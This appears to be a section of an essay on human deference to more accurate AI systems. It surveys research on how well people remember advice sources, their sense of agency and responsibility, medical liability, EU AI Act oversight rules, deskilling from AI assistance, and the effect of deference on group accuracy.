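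People probably find it harder to know why they deferred than to know that they did. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice. People could similarly misjudge why they followed an AI's advice. Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation followed only by a restatement of the dilemma persuaded people as well as one with good reasons. Someone who credits a chatbot's good reasons might therefore have followed its advice without them.

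### Remembering the source later

A person who knows she is deferring may forget within a week that she did, which would be a failure of source memory. According to the leading theory, the source monitoring framework, people infer a source from what else they remember, such as how a page looked, where they were, how they felt and how hard they had to think, rather than retrieving it directly. When these details aren't enough to identify the source, they rely on how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind.

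People remember material better if they produced it themselves, but they can confuse it with similar material from other people. In one experiment, participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences that an experimenter gave them, and later misattributed much of the material. A chatbot's text is fluent and fits the user's project, so it is probably easy to confuse with the user's own work.

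Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this with 184 people. Participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to deal with plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences, so each item could involve AI in both steps, one step or neither. About a week later, they saw 40 of their sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered it and whether they had used AI for the idea and for the sentence.

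People named the source most accurately when they had done both steps alone. The table shows how much lower the odds of naming it correctly were when AI had helped with one step.

| Who produced what | Odds of naming the idea's source correctly | Odds of naming the sentence's source correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Idea with AI, sentence alone | 95% lower | 65% lower |
| Idea alone, sentence with AI | 86% lower | 63% lower |

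A fall in odds differs from a fall in percentage points. If someone correctly names the source of work she did alone 90 percent of the time, her odds of being right are 9 to 1. With odds 95 percent lower, or 0.45 to 1, she would be right about 31 percent of the time. With odds 86 percent lower, she would be right about 56 percent of the time.

When people had used AI for both steps, they did better than these figures would suggest, though still worse than when they had worked alone. This may be because people remember only whether AI was involved in an item and assume the same source for both steps. They would then answer correctly only when both steps had the same source. Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences.

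If the same pattern holds for deference, careful users could be worse than careless ones at remembering where an answer came from. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer has little memory of working on it, which may help her recognize later that it wasn't hers. If she instead checks the answer, rewrites it and adds a point of her own, she will remember doing some of the thinking and may forget that the conclusion came from the chatbot. Shaw and Nave's classification would count this as offloading, not surrender, even though she could later be mistaken about the source.

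People forget human sources as well as AI ones. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 people 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified picture of one of six websites. Three of the sites, such as ChatGPT, offered AI-written content, and the other three, such as an online encyclopedia, offered content written by people. The participants thought they were preparing for a pub quiz, but were then unexpectedly tested on where each statement had appeared.

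Metzger and colleagues fitted a model that separates memory from lucky guessing. The probability that participants recognized a statement they had seen was 0.79. They almost never remembered which site a statement came from. When they had forgotten the site, the probability of remembering that it was an AI site was zero, and the probability of remembering that it was a human site was 0.12. The researchers think participants may not have paid attention to the sources. Participants couldn't have used later news that one of the sites was unreliable, even though they hadn't confused the AI's statements with their own ideas.

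Neither memory experiment tested advice from a more accurate system. The ocean-cleanup task had no right answers, and Zindulka and colleagues asked who had produced each idea, not why anyone believed it. Metzger and colleagues chose statements that most people would be unsure about, and participants had no reason to think that one site was better than another. The autocomplete, shopping and stock experiments have a similar limitation, because they measured opinions and preferences. A patient may remember the source of a diagnosis much better, because the diagnosis matters to her and she had a reason to consult that source.

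### Feedback, warnings and records

Feedback on whether answers were right is the remedy with the best evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions, depending on the participant's group. The fifth discussion measured how much participants still relied on it.

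| | Relied on an AI that had always been right | Relied on an AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to tell a good adviser from a bad one, even after several minutes of conversation about each question. With feedback, they relied on the AI heavily at first and cut back when they saw it make mistakes. Shaw and Nave combined feedback with money, so we can't tell from their results which one made people more selective. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback can make a large difference when a system is wrong every time, but a superior system makes far fewer mistakes for people to learn from.

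Feedback helps a person judge whether a system deserves deference. But she could learn that and still forget which of her beliefs came from the system, which is the problem that worries Shaw and Nave.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the autocomplete tool's bias before they used it and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the tool's influence. A writer can't tell from a general warning which of her sentences the tool has shaped, or what she would have thought without it.

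A record could supply some of that information. Zindulka and colleagues describe HaLLMark, a writing tool that records the user's prompts and the AI's contributions. Its designers were concerned with accountability and ownership, and had no research to draw on about how well people remember their work with AI. This record should help writers who have to declare which passages came from a chatbot. It might also improve their memory, or they might rely on the record instead.

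People seem to need records to know how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI on 33 percent of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47 percent. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's estimates of their chatbot use with their chat records. Participants underestimated how often they asked a chatbot to answer personal questions for them and overestimated their other uses. Many were surprised by the records and often said they intended to ask such questions less. Their intentions don't show that they later did so, or that they should, since some of the advice may have been good.

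A chat log also doesn't show whether the user believed what the chatbot wrote, checked it or already thought the same. Asking users for their own answer first and storing it next to the chatbot's would show where they changed their minds. This would be tedious for everyday questions, but a hospital could do it for diagnoses. Wang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, something similar for shopping sites, which could show people afterwards which source had influenced them most.

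Even a person who knows that an AI has influenced her may not do anything about it. The people who received tailored advice about stocks felt its influence and changed their rankings anyway. If the advice comes from a more accurate system, changing their rankings may be the right response.

### Testing awareness with a better system

To test Shaw and Nave's warning when deference is rational, researchers would need a system clearly more accurate than the participants. Suppose the system is right 90 percent of the time and the participants 75 percent, as in the earlier example with independent errors. The researchers could tell participants the system's record to give them a good reason to defer.

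To measure deference in the new experiment, it would be better to record the participant's answer before she sees the system's and look for changes than to count how often she follows wrong answers. She would disagree with the system on about 12 of the 40 questions, but the system would be wrong on only four, and she would have got about three of those right alone. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people changed their judgment in 32.7 percent of the cases where an AI disagreed with them and in 0.3 percent of those where it agreed, so almost all of the changes were responses to the disagreement.

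After each final answer, the researchers would ask the participant whether she had worked it out, checked the system's answer or adopted it without checking. They would also ask how likely her final answer was to be right, and how likely she would have been to get it right alone. These questions could make people pay attention to their deference, so a second group should answer them only at the end. A third group should see the system's answer from the start, as most chatbot users do. The researchers could not tell from a single answer whether someone in that group had deferred, but they could compare the group's answers with those of people who had no system.

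Researchers could test whether people know why they deferred by randomly varying the advice, for example by making some explanations longer but no more informative. They could then compare what participants said had persuaded them with what affected whether they deferred. If longer explanations persuaded more people and nobody mentioned length, people would have been wrong about their reasons even though they knew they had deferred.

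A week later, participants would answer the same questions again without the system and say where each answer came from. The researchers would then tell them that the system had been unreliable on one kind of question, such as drug interactions, and let them revise their answers. Participants who had kept track of their sources would reconsider the drug interaction answers they had taken from the system, but not those they had worked out themselves.

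Some participants should receive the same answers from a human expert. If they forgot the source just as often, the problem would be how people remember advice in general, and AI would matter mainly because people consult it about so many things. Another group should see a record of their first answers and the system's answers when they are told about the fault. Comparing their revisions with the other participants' would show whether a record can make up for what people forget.

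## Who has decided when a person follows a machine?

People can remember that an answer came from an AI system and still be unsure whose decision it was to act on it. Shaw and Nave warn that the line between human and machine agency blurs, but "agency" could mean causing a decision, feeling that one made it, or having to answer for it. Each can occur without the others. If a bank clerk rejects a loan application on a program's recommendation, the program's score may have determined the decision, the clerk may feel that she only passed it on, and the customer may still expect the bank to explain it.

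### Who caused the decision

A cause usually makes a difference to what happens. If the clerk would have approved the loan had the program recommended approval, the program's recommendation helped cause the rejection. If she always does what the program recommends, her own view of a particular customer makes no difference. But either she or a manager decided that she would work this way. People are therefore still among the causes of a decision when they follow a system, though the person who mattered most may have acted months earlier.

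How a choice feels is a poor guide to what caused it. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) discusses forcing, in which a magician steers a spectator toward a particular card while she feels she is choosing freely. Toida distinguishes the sense of having made a decision from the sense of controlling one's movements and their results. Someone who picks up an object because an experimenter told her to may feel in full control of her hand without feeling that the choice was hers. A doctor who clicks "accept" on an AI system's diagnosis could be in the same position.

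### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists use the term sense of agency for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Researchers can measure it directly by asking people how much control they had or how far they caused something. They can also measure it indirectly, by how long people judge the delay between an action and its effect to be. When people press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the delay as shorter than it was, and shorter than they judge it when something else moves their finger. Patrick Haggard and his colleagues reported this in 2002 and named it intentional binding. Researchers have since treated a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

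Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures with 13 people who steered a simulated aircraft away from other planes. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level the system chose the heading, at the third it also set the heading, and at the fourth it also engaged the heading while participants watched. Participants estimated the delay between the heading taking effect and a message about whether the conflict was over. After every nine trials, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver.

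The ratings fell and the estimated delays grew longer with each step up in automation, so the two measures agreed. People pressed the same button at the first three levels, so the change must have come from how much they had done before pressing it. By analogy, a doctor who only signs off on a system's diagnosis may feel that she decided less, even though nothing happens until she signs.

The measures do not always agree. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, asked people to stop a circle from growing before it turned red and they lost points. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a program that might stop the circle first. After each trial, they estimated the delay between a tone and the circle's change of color by holding down a key for that long, and then rated their control from 1 to 100. For the delay estimates, the table covers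 only the trials in which the participant stopped the circle.

| | Alone | With Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (123 people): control rating | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Experiment 1: estimated delay ÷ real delay | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 2 (102 people): control rating | 71.6 | 62.0 |
| Experiment 2: estimated delay ÷ real delay | 0.89 | 0.84 |

People reported less control with Bobby, but they also gave shorter time estimates, a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The evidence for the shorter estimates was weaker than for the lower ratings. People who thought Bobby was only watching felt about as much control as when alone, so his mere presence did not lower the ratings. Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect how people assign responsibility, while the time estimates reflect how strongly they link an action to its effect.

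The measures differ in another way when people give instructions to a computer. In the second experiment of *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants pressed a key, a computer voice called out "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. Some keys let the participant pick the direction, while the space bar left it to chance. Time estimates from the 47 people in the analysis suggested that they had a sense of agency over the voice but not over the character's movement, whichever key they used. When asked, however, they mostly said that they had caused the movement if they had picked the direction, and mostly denied it if they had not.

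Their answers fit the facts better than their time estimates did, which is one reason to doubt that the illusion measures agency. Another is that it also occurs when people don't act at all, for example when they watch a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) cite that experiment in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*. In their own experiment, the illusion was about equally strong whether people controlled a cursor alone, with a computer or with another person, and they conclude that it mainly reflects how predictable the effect of a movement is. The illusion also involves delays of a few seconds at most, whereas a doctor may learn months later whether a diagnosis was right. To study deference, it makes more sense to ask people directly about both the decision and its result.

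### Feeling responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants saw six possible actions each time, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. The AI kept the right action available in the first nine emergencies. In the tenth, every action led to a crash so that all participants would experience one.

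People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, although the AI had ruled out four of their options. The group with one action also made the most accurate decisions, while having two or four actions instead of six did not improve accuracy. A designer could therefore keep users feeling responsible by leaving them a second option, even a useless one, but Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

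In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI suggestions lowered people's sense of owning a proposal by about one point on a seven-point scale. Suggestions that imitated the writer's earlier style restored about 0.4 points across the writing tasks, though imitating someone's style doesn't give them more say in what to write.

Feeling less responsible may also make people less careful. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them explanations of its answers. The explanations helped people avoid wrong advice in one way, but they also led people to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible. People who did either tended to adopt more wrong advice. Since the researchers did not assign feelings of responsibility at random, people may instead have shifted responsibility to the AI because they were already relying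 on it.

### The responsibility gap

We normally hold people responsible for harm only if they helped cause it and could have understood what they were doing. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. The maker can't predict what the machine will do after it has learned from new data, and the operator can't control it closely enough. He called this the responsibility gap.

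Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody it would be fair to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the person it harmed, no official who can justify it to the public, and nobody who sees it as their job to prevent the next mistake. Closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a harmed patient may receive an insurance payment but no explanation.

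The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish noticed a different danger, that people will fill the gap by blaming the wrong person. She calls the human nearest to an automated system its "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot abruptly handed control to confused pilots. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

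Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025) take a stricter view of the user in *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*. They argue that researchers who hand over part of their work to AI enhancements, such as implants, are no less responsible for mistakes in the result. The company that designed and sold the enhancement may sometimes share responsibility.

This is convincing for a researcher who chose to use the AI, could check its work before publishing, and put her name on the paper. It is much less convincing for someone with seven seconds to approve the only action on a screen. *When Doctors and AI Interact* bases responsibility on being able to act otherwise, and by that standard the drone overseer with one available action bore little responsibility. Most doctors fall between these cases. They can reject a system's answer, but a hospital may have chosen the system for them and given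 them ten minutes per patient.

### Whom people blame

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, people were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly protect the doctor.

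Later mock trials concerned a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the radiologist's defense was weaker if an AI had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, participants sided with the patient about half the time. That share fell to a third when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, probably because the mistake then seemed easier to make.

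Jurors' judgments also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Almost 75 percent of mock jurors thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alert, compared with 53 percent when he read it once without the AI and again with it. His error and the harm to the patient were the same in both cases, so jurors seem to have given him credit for the extra care.

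People sometimes favor a person who intervenes over one who goes along with the machine. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* reports three experiments with 1,811 people on accidents in which some harm was unavoidable. Participants judged ordinary drivers by whether they had minimized the harm, but judged people supervising self-driving cars by whether they had acted, and were more favorable to those who had.

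Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, describe an experiment by Petersen and Almor that compared "Dr. AI advised" with "The AI system was used to advise". The wording changed how people assigned responsibility for harm, especially people with little experience of such systems.

Mock jurors read short scenarios and usually don't deliberate as a real jury would. Some legal systems also leave the question to court-appointed experts, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Still, the American results give doctors a reason to follow AI advice that has little to do with whether the advice is right. Courts see only the overrides that went badly, because a doctor who overrides a system and saves the patient doesn't end up in a malpractice trial.

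### A doctor follows, and a doctor overrides

Suppose a system reads 90 percent of scans correctly and a doctor 75 percent, as in the earlier examples. Their errors are independent, and half of the patients have a tumor. The doctor thinks she sees a tumor on one scan, but the system classifies it as clear. She follows the system and sends the patient home. On another scan, the system finds a tumor where she sees none. She overrides it and sends that patient home too. Both patients turn out to have tumors.

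The harm is the same, but she took very different risks. On the evidence she had, the morning patient had a 25 percent chance of a tumor and the afternoon patient a 75 percent chance.

The morning's mistake may still feel worse, because she had the right answer and gave it up. Always following this system would prevent three of her mistakes for every one like this, but no patient will draw her attention to the mistakes she avoided. If the hospital records her first reading, the patient's lawyer can show the court that she saw the tumor. The mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed the bleed himself, so we can't infer from their verdicts how a jury would treat her.

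On the preemption view, she was right to follow the system in the morning if she had no special reason to doubt it on that scan. Its result replaced her reading, and the error was bad luck. In the afternoon she was wrong to override it, unless she knew something it had missed, such as a finding from an earlier scan.

On the total evidence view, the verdict about the afternoon is the same, but she may have made a mistake in the morning. She was right to think the scan was probably clear, but a 25 percent chance of a tumor may have been a good reason to order a second scan. If so, her mistake was ignoring her doubt after she deferred, rather than deferring.

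People who hold the third position would also ask whether she knew she was deferring. If she followed the system because of its record, she can give the patient that reason, and it is a real one even though the result was terrible. If she accepted the verdict in a hurry and never noticed that she had dropped her own reading, she can't honestly give that reason. The afternoon decision was more fully her own, but that doesn't excuse taking a 75 percent risk with someone's life.

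She owes both patients an explanation, but she deserves much more blame for the afternoon. The hospital is also accountable for the morning, because it chose the system and decided what should happen when a doctor disagrees with it. It could have required a second scan after every disagreement, though with these figures that would mean 30 extra scans for every 100 patients.

### What European law asks of overseers

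Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, hiring and lending. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
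- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Another article requires organizations that use such systems to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply under either timetable to makers of diagnostic systems that count as high-risk medical devices.

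The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since warnings about a biased autocomplete tool did not reduce its influence on writers. The clause also mentions only over-reliance. In many of the experiments where the system was more accurate, people lost more by overruling it too often than by relying on it too much, and a doctor who had learned only to resist automation bias might overrule it even more.

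In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but include little about whether they can realistically do it. For example, people who supervise AI agents get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### Accountability in name only

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the evidence suggests they often can't. He concluded that such rules let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote him to support their criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it with greenwashing because a company can use it to make a system sound safe without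 showing that the human affects the decisions.

People's legal rights can also be weaker when a human makes a decision in name only. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects people against important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank might try to avoid this rule by having a clerk approve every rejection. The EU's highest court made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

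Defenders of human oversight can reply that someone must be answerable for a decision. A patient can't get an apology from a program or see it lose its license, and if no named person has to explain the decision, perhaps nobody will try to prevent the next mistake. This is a good reason to name someone, but it need not be the last person to handle the decision. Someone who can't change the outcome can do little to prevent mistakes, and naming her creates the crumple zone that Elish describes.

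It would be fairer to hold people answerable for what they control. The doctor would answer for whether she used the system on the right kind of case and considered what she knew about the patient. The hospital would answer for choosing the system, auditing it and giving doctors time to disagree. The maker would answer for faults in the system and for what it told customers. Green similarly proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

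People can be compensated for an injury before everyone agrees on whom to blame. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a patient injured by a defective diagnostic system can claim against its maker without proving negligence. She would still have to show that the system was defective, and one mistake by a system that is right 90 percent of the time may not prove that.

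## What repeated deference does to skill and to independent judgment

Holding a doctor answerable for how she uses an AI system makes sense only if she could still read a scan without it. She may lose that ability by deferring, even if each deference is justified. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which models workers who start their careers with an AI tool, describes how following advice that is usually right is rational in each decision but removes the practice through which people become experts. A group that defers can also lose the disagreements that would have exposed the system's mistakes.

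### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which examine the bowel for growths. In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Because it ran only on some days, the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after it was installed.

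The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures to 22.4 percent of 648. The true fall was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and a fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This observational study can't exclude other causes, because nobody assigned doctors to AI at random and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, perhaps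 because those rates had been unusually high by chance.

Another result suggests that something besides skill had changed. On days with the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, no more than they had found alone before the AI was introduced. Either their skill had fallen so far that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or the workload had changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

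| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before, after adjusting for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. Doctors who are used to AI help may pay less attention on days without it.

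The Norwegian result is not conclusive either. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and two of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last period. In another study, doctors' detection without AI held steady over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, presents the data as reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

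### People who are still learning

Someone who has not yet acquired a skill may never acquire it if she always defers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Some could use an AI assistant and the others coded by hand. On a quiz a few minutes later, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which programmers need to do to check an AI's work. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

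Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the 12 developers who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged less than 40 percent, while the 12 who asked it to explain things averaged at least 65 percent. But the developers chose how to use it themselves, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

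A larger experiment shows how much such choices can mislead. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 11 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the sidebar without warning for three more problems. The table covers 585 people.

| | Solved the last three problems |
|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77% |
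| Had AI | 71% |
| – asked it mainly for answers | 65% |
| – asked it for hints or clarification | 76% |
| – said they did not use it | 89% |

The 77 and 71 percent figures come from randomly assigned groups, so the AI probably caused the difference. The last three rows group people by their own choices. Those who ignored the AI did better than those who never had it, presumably because they were more able or more motivated, though all the groups had done about equally well on a short test at the start. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, so the AI group more likely missed some practice or lost patience when the help stopped.

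Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that AI can both help and harm learning. In a study of nearly 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48 percent but lowered later exam performance by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of the loss. In another study, undergraduates who had used ordinary AI tools to learn a topic scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without AI, and their advantage lasted at least a week. *Coach not crutch* (2025) also found that people who practiced writing with AI improved more on a test the next day than those who practiced without it.

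National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* describes a trial at the University of Minnesota in which some law students used AI to summarize legal materials. All the students then applied the materials to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier wrote better answers. The researchers think this is because they had better summaries to build on. If so, the trial doesn't show that they had become better at legal reasoning.

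Experience may affect how much people learn from using AI. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, in Market Business News, describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which an AI assistant improved the drafts of those who used it. When the lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI, those with at least seven years' experience who had used the assistant did better than similar lawyers who had never had it, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Perhaps experienced lawyers can tell why the AI's wording is better than their own, while junior lawyers just accept it.

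Most of these experiments lasted minutes or weeks, so they can't show what happens over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. AI companies' usage data can't settle the question because it mostly records people using skills they already have. The experiments do suggest that people learn less when they ask AI for finished answers than when they ask for hints and explanations.

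### When a lost skill matters

People have given up many skills without regret. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, and few engineers can work out a square root by hand. If a system is reliable and always available, practicing what it does may be a waste of time.

Occasional outages do little to change this. Suppose a doctor is right 75 percent of the time and a system 90 percent, as in the earlier examples, and years of deferring lower her own accuracy to 65 percent. If the system is down for 100 of her next 10,000 cases, she gets 10 fewer of those right than she would have at her original accuracy. On the other 9,900, she gets 1,485 more right by following the system than she would have at her original accuracy.

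Losing a skill matters more if the system fails when mistakes do the most harm. The best evidence on this comes from aviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their ability to handle the controls, but get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. Pilots need these abilities when the automation stops working.

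A hospital may also withdraw a system permanently because its maker closes or an audit finds a fault. Until the doctor relearned her skill, she would make ten more mistakes in every 100 cases than if she had kept it. But the loss need not be total. Riva and colleagues discuss a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which agents kept part of their AI-assisted productivity gains during outages.

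Lost skill also makes it harder to check a system that is working. When the doctor was right 75 percent of the time, overruling the system when they disagreed improved accuracy only if she was more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 65 percent, she would have to be more than about 4.8 times as likely. A hospital that relies on her to catch the system's mistakes therefore needs her to maintain her skill.

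### Five people and one system

Suppose five people answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If they vote, the majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.896

If all five defer to a system that is right 90 percent of the time, their answers will be right 90 percent of the time. Each person gains 15 percentage points by deferring, but the group gains only 0.4.

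The group does better if the five judge separately and then vote together with the system, counting its answer as two votes. An answer then needs four of the seven votes. When the system is right, only two of the five people have to agree with it, which happens 98.4 percent of the time. When it is wrong, four of the five have to be right, which happens 63.3 percent of the time. The group's accuracy is therefore

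0.9 × 0.984 + 0.1 × 0.633 ≈ 0.949

The system gets two votes because its answer is as strong a piece of evidence as two people agreeing. Each independent source multiplies the odds that an answer is right. A person's odds of being right are 3 to 1, so two people who agree multiply the odds by 3 × 3 = 9. The system's odds of being right are 9 to 1, so it also multiplies them by 9.

In 100 questions, this group overrules the system about 7.7 times and is right about 6.3 of those times. The separate answers also help a supervisor find the system's mistakes. At least three of the five people will disagree with the system on about nine of the ten questions it gets wrong and about nine of the 90 it gets right, so she could find about nine of the ten mistakes by re-examining about 18 questions. If everyone had deferred, she could not use disagreement to find them.

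A little deference can help a group that votes by simple majority when the system has no vote of its own. If one or two of the five people copy the system's answer and the others judge for themselves, the majority is right 92.8 percent of the time, because the system's answer now gets one or two votes. If a third person starts copying, the system's answer always wins and the group's accuracy falls to 90 percent, even though copying raises that person's own accuracy from 75 to 90 percent.

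Lost skill makes the group's loss worse. If years of deferring had lowered each person's own accuracy to 65 percent, overruling the system would improve accuracy only when all five disagreed with it. The best accuracy they could reach with the system would fall from 94.9 percent to 90.7, so going back to separate judgments would hardly help.

### When people and the system make the same mistakes

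The 94.9 percent figure depends on errors being independent. In the next table, each person is still right 75 percent of the time overall but does worse on the questions that the system gets wrong. People's errors are otherwise independent of each other.

| Each person's accuracy when the system is wrong | Majority of the five | The five plus the system | System's mistakes that most of the five dispute |
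|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 89.6% | 94.9% | 90% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 91.0% | 50% |
| 25% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 10% |

The gain from separate judgment shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.0 and then disappears. In the bottom row, the group should not overrule the system even when all five people reject its answer, because their disagreement gives odds of only about 3.5 to 1 against the answer, while the system's record gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor.

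Real groups may often be close to the middle row. In the study by Berger and colleagues, the tie-breakers judged without advice and rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 percent of the time. A group can make its judgments more independent by choosing people with different training or giving them different evidence.

### Agreement that adds no evidence

Suppose a patient thinks there is an even chance that she has a disease, and then five doctors all tell her she has it. If each doctor is right 75 percent of the time and they judged independently, the odds that she has it are 3⁵, or 243, to 1. If all five took their answer from the same system, and it is right 90 percent of the time, the odds are only 9 to 1, because she learned the system's conclusion from the first doctor and the other four repeated it.

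If the patient treated the five answers as independent, she would be committing the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues model. To avoid it, she has to ask each doctor how they reached their answer, and a doctor who has forgotten can't tell her.

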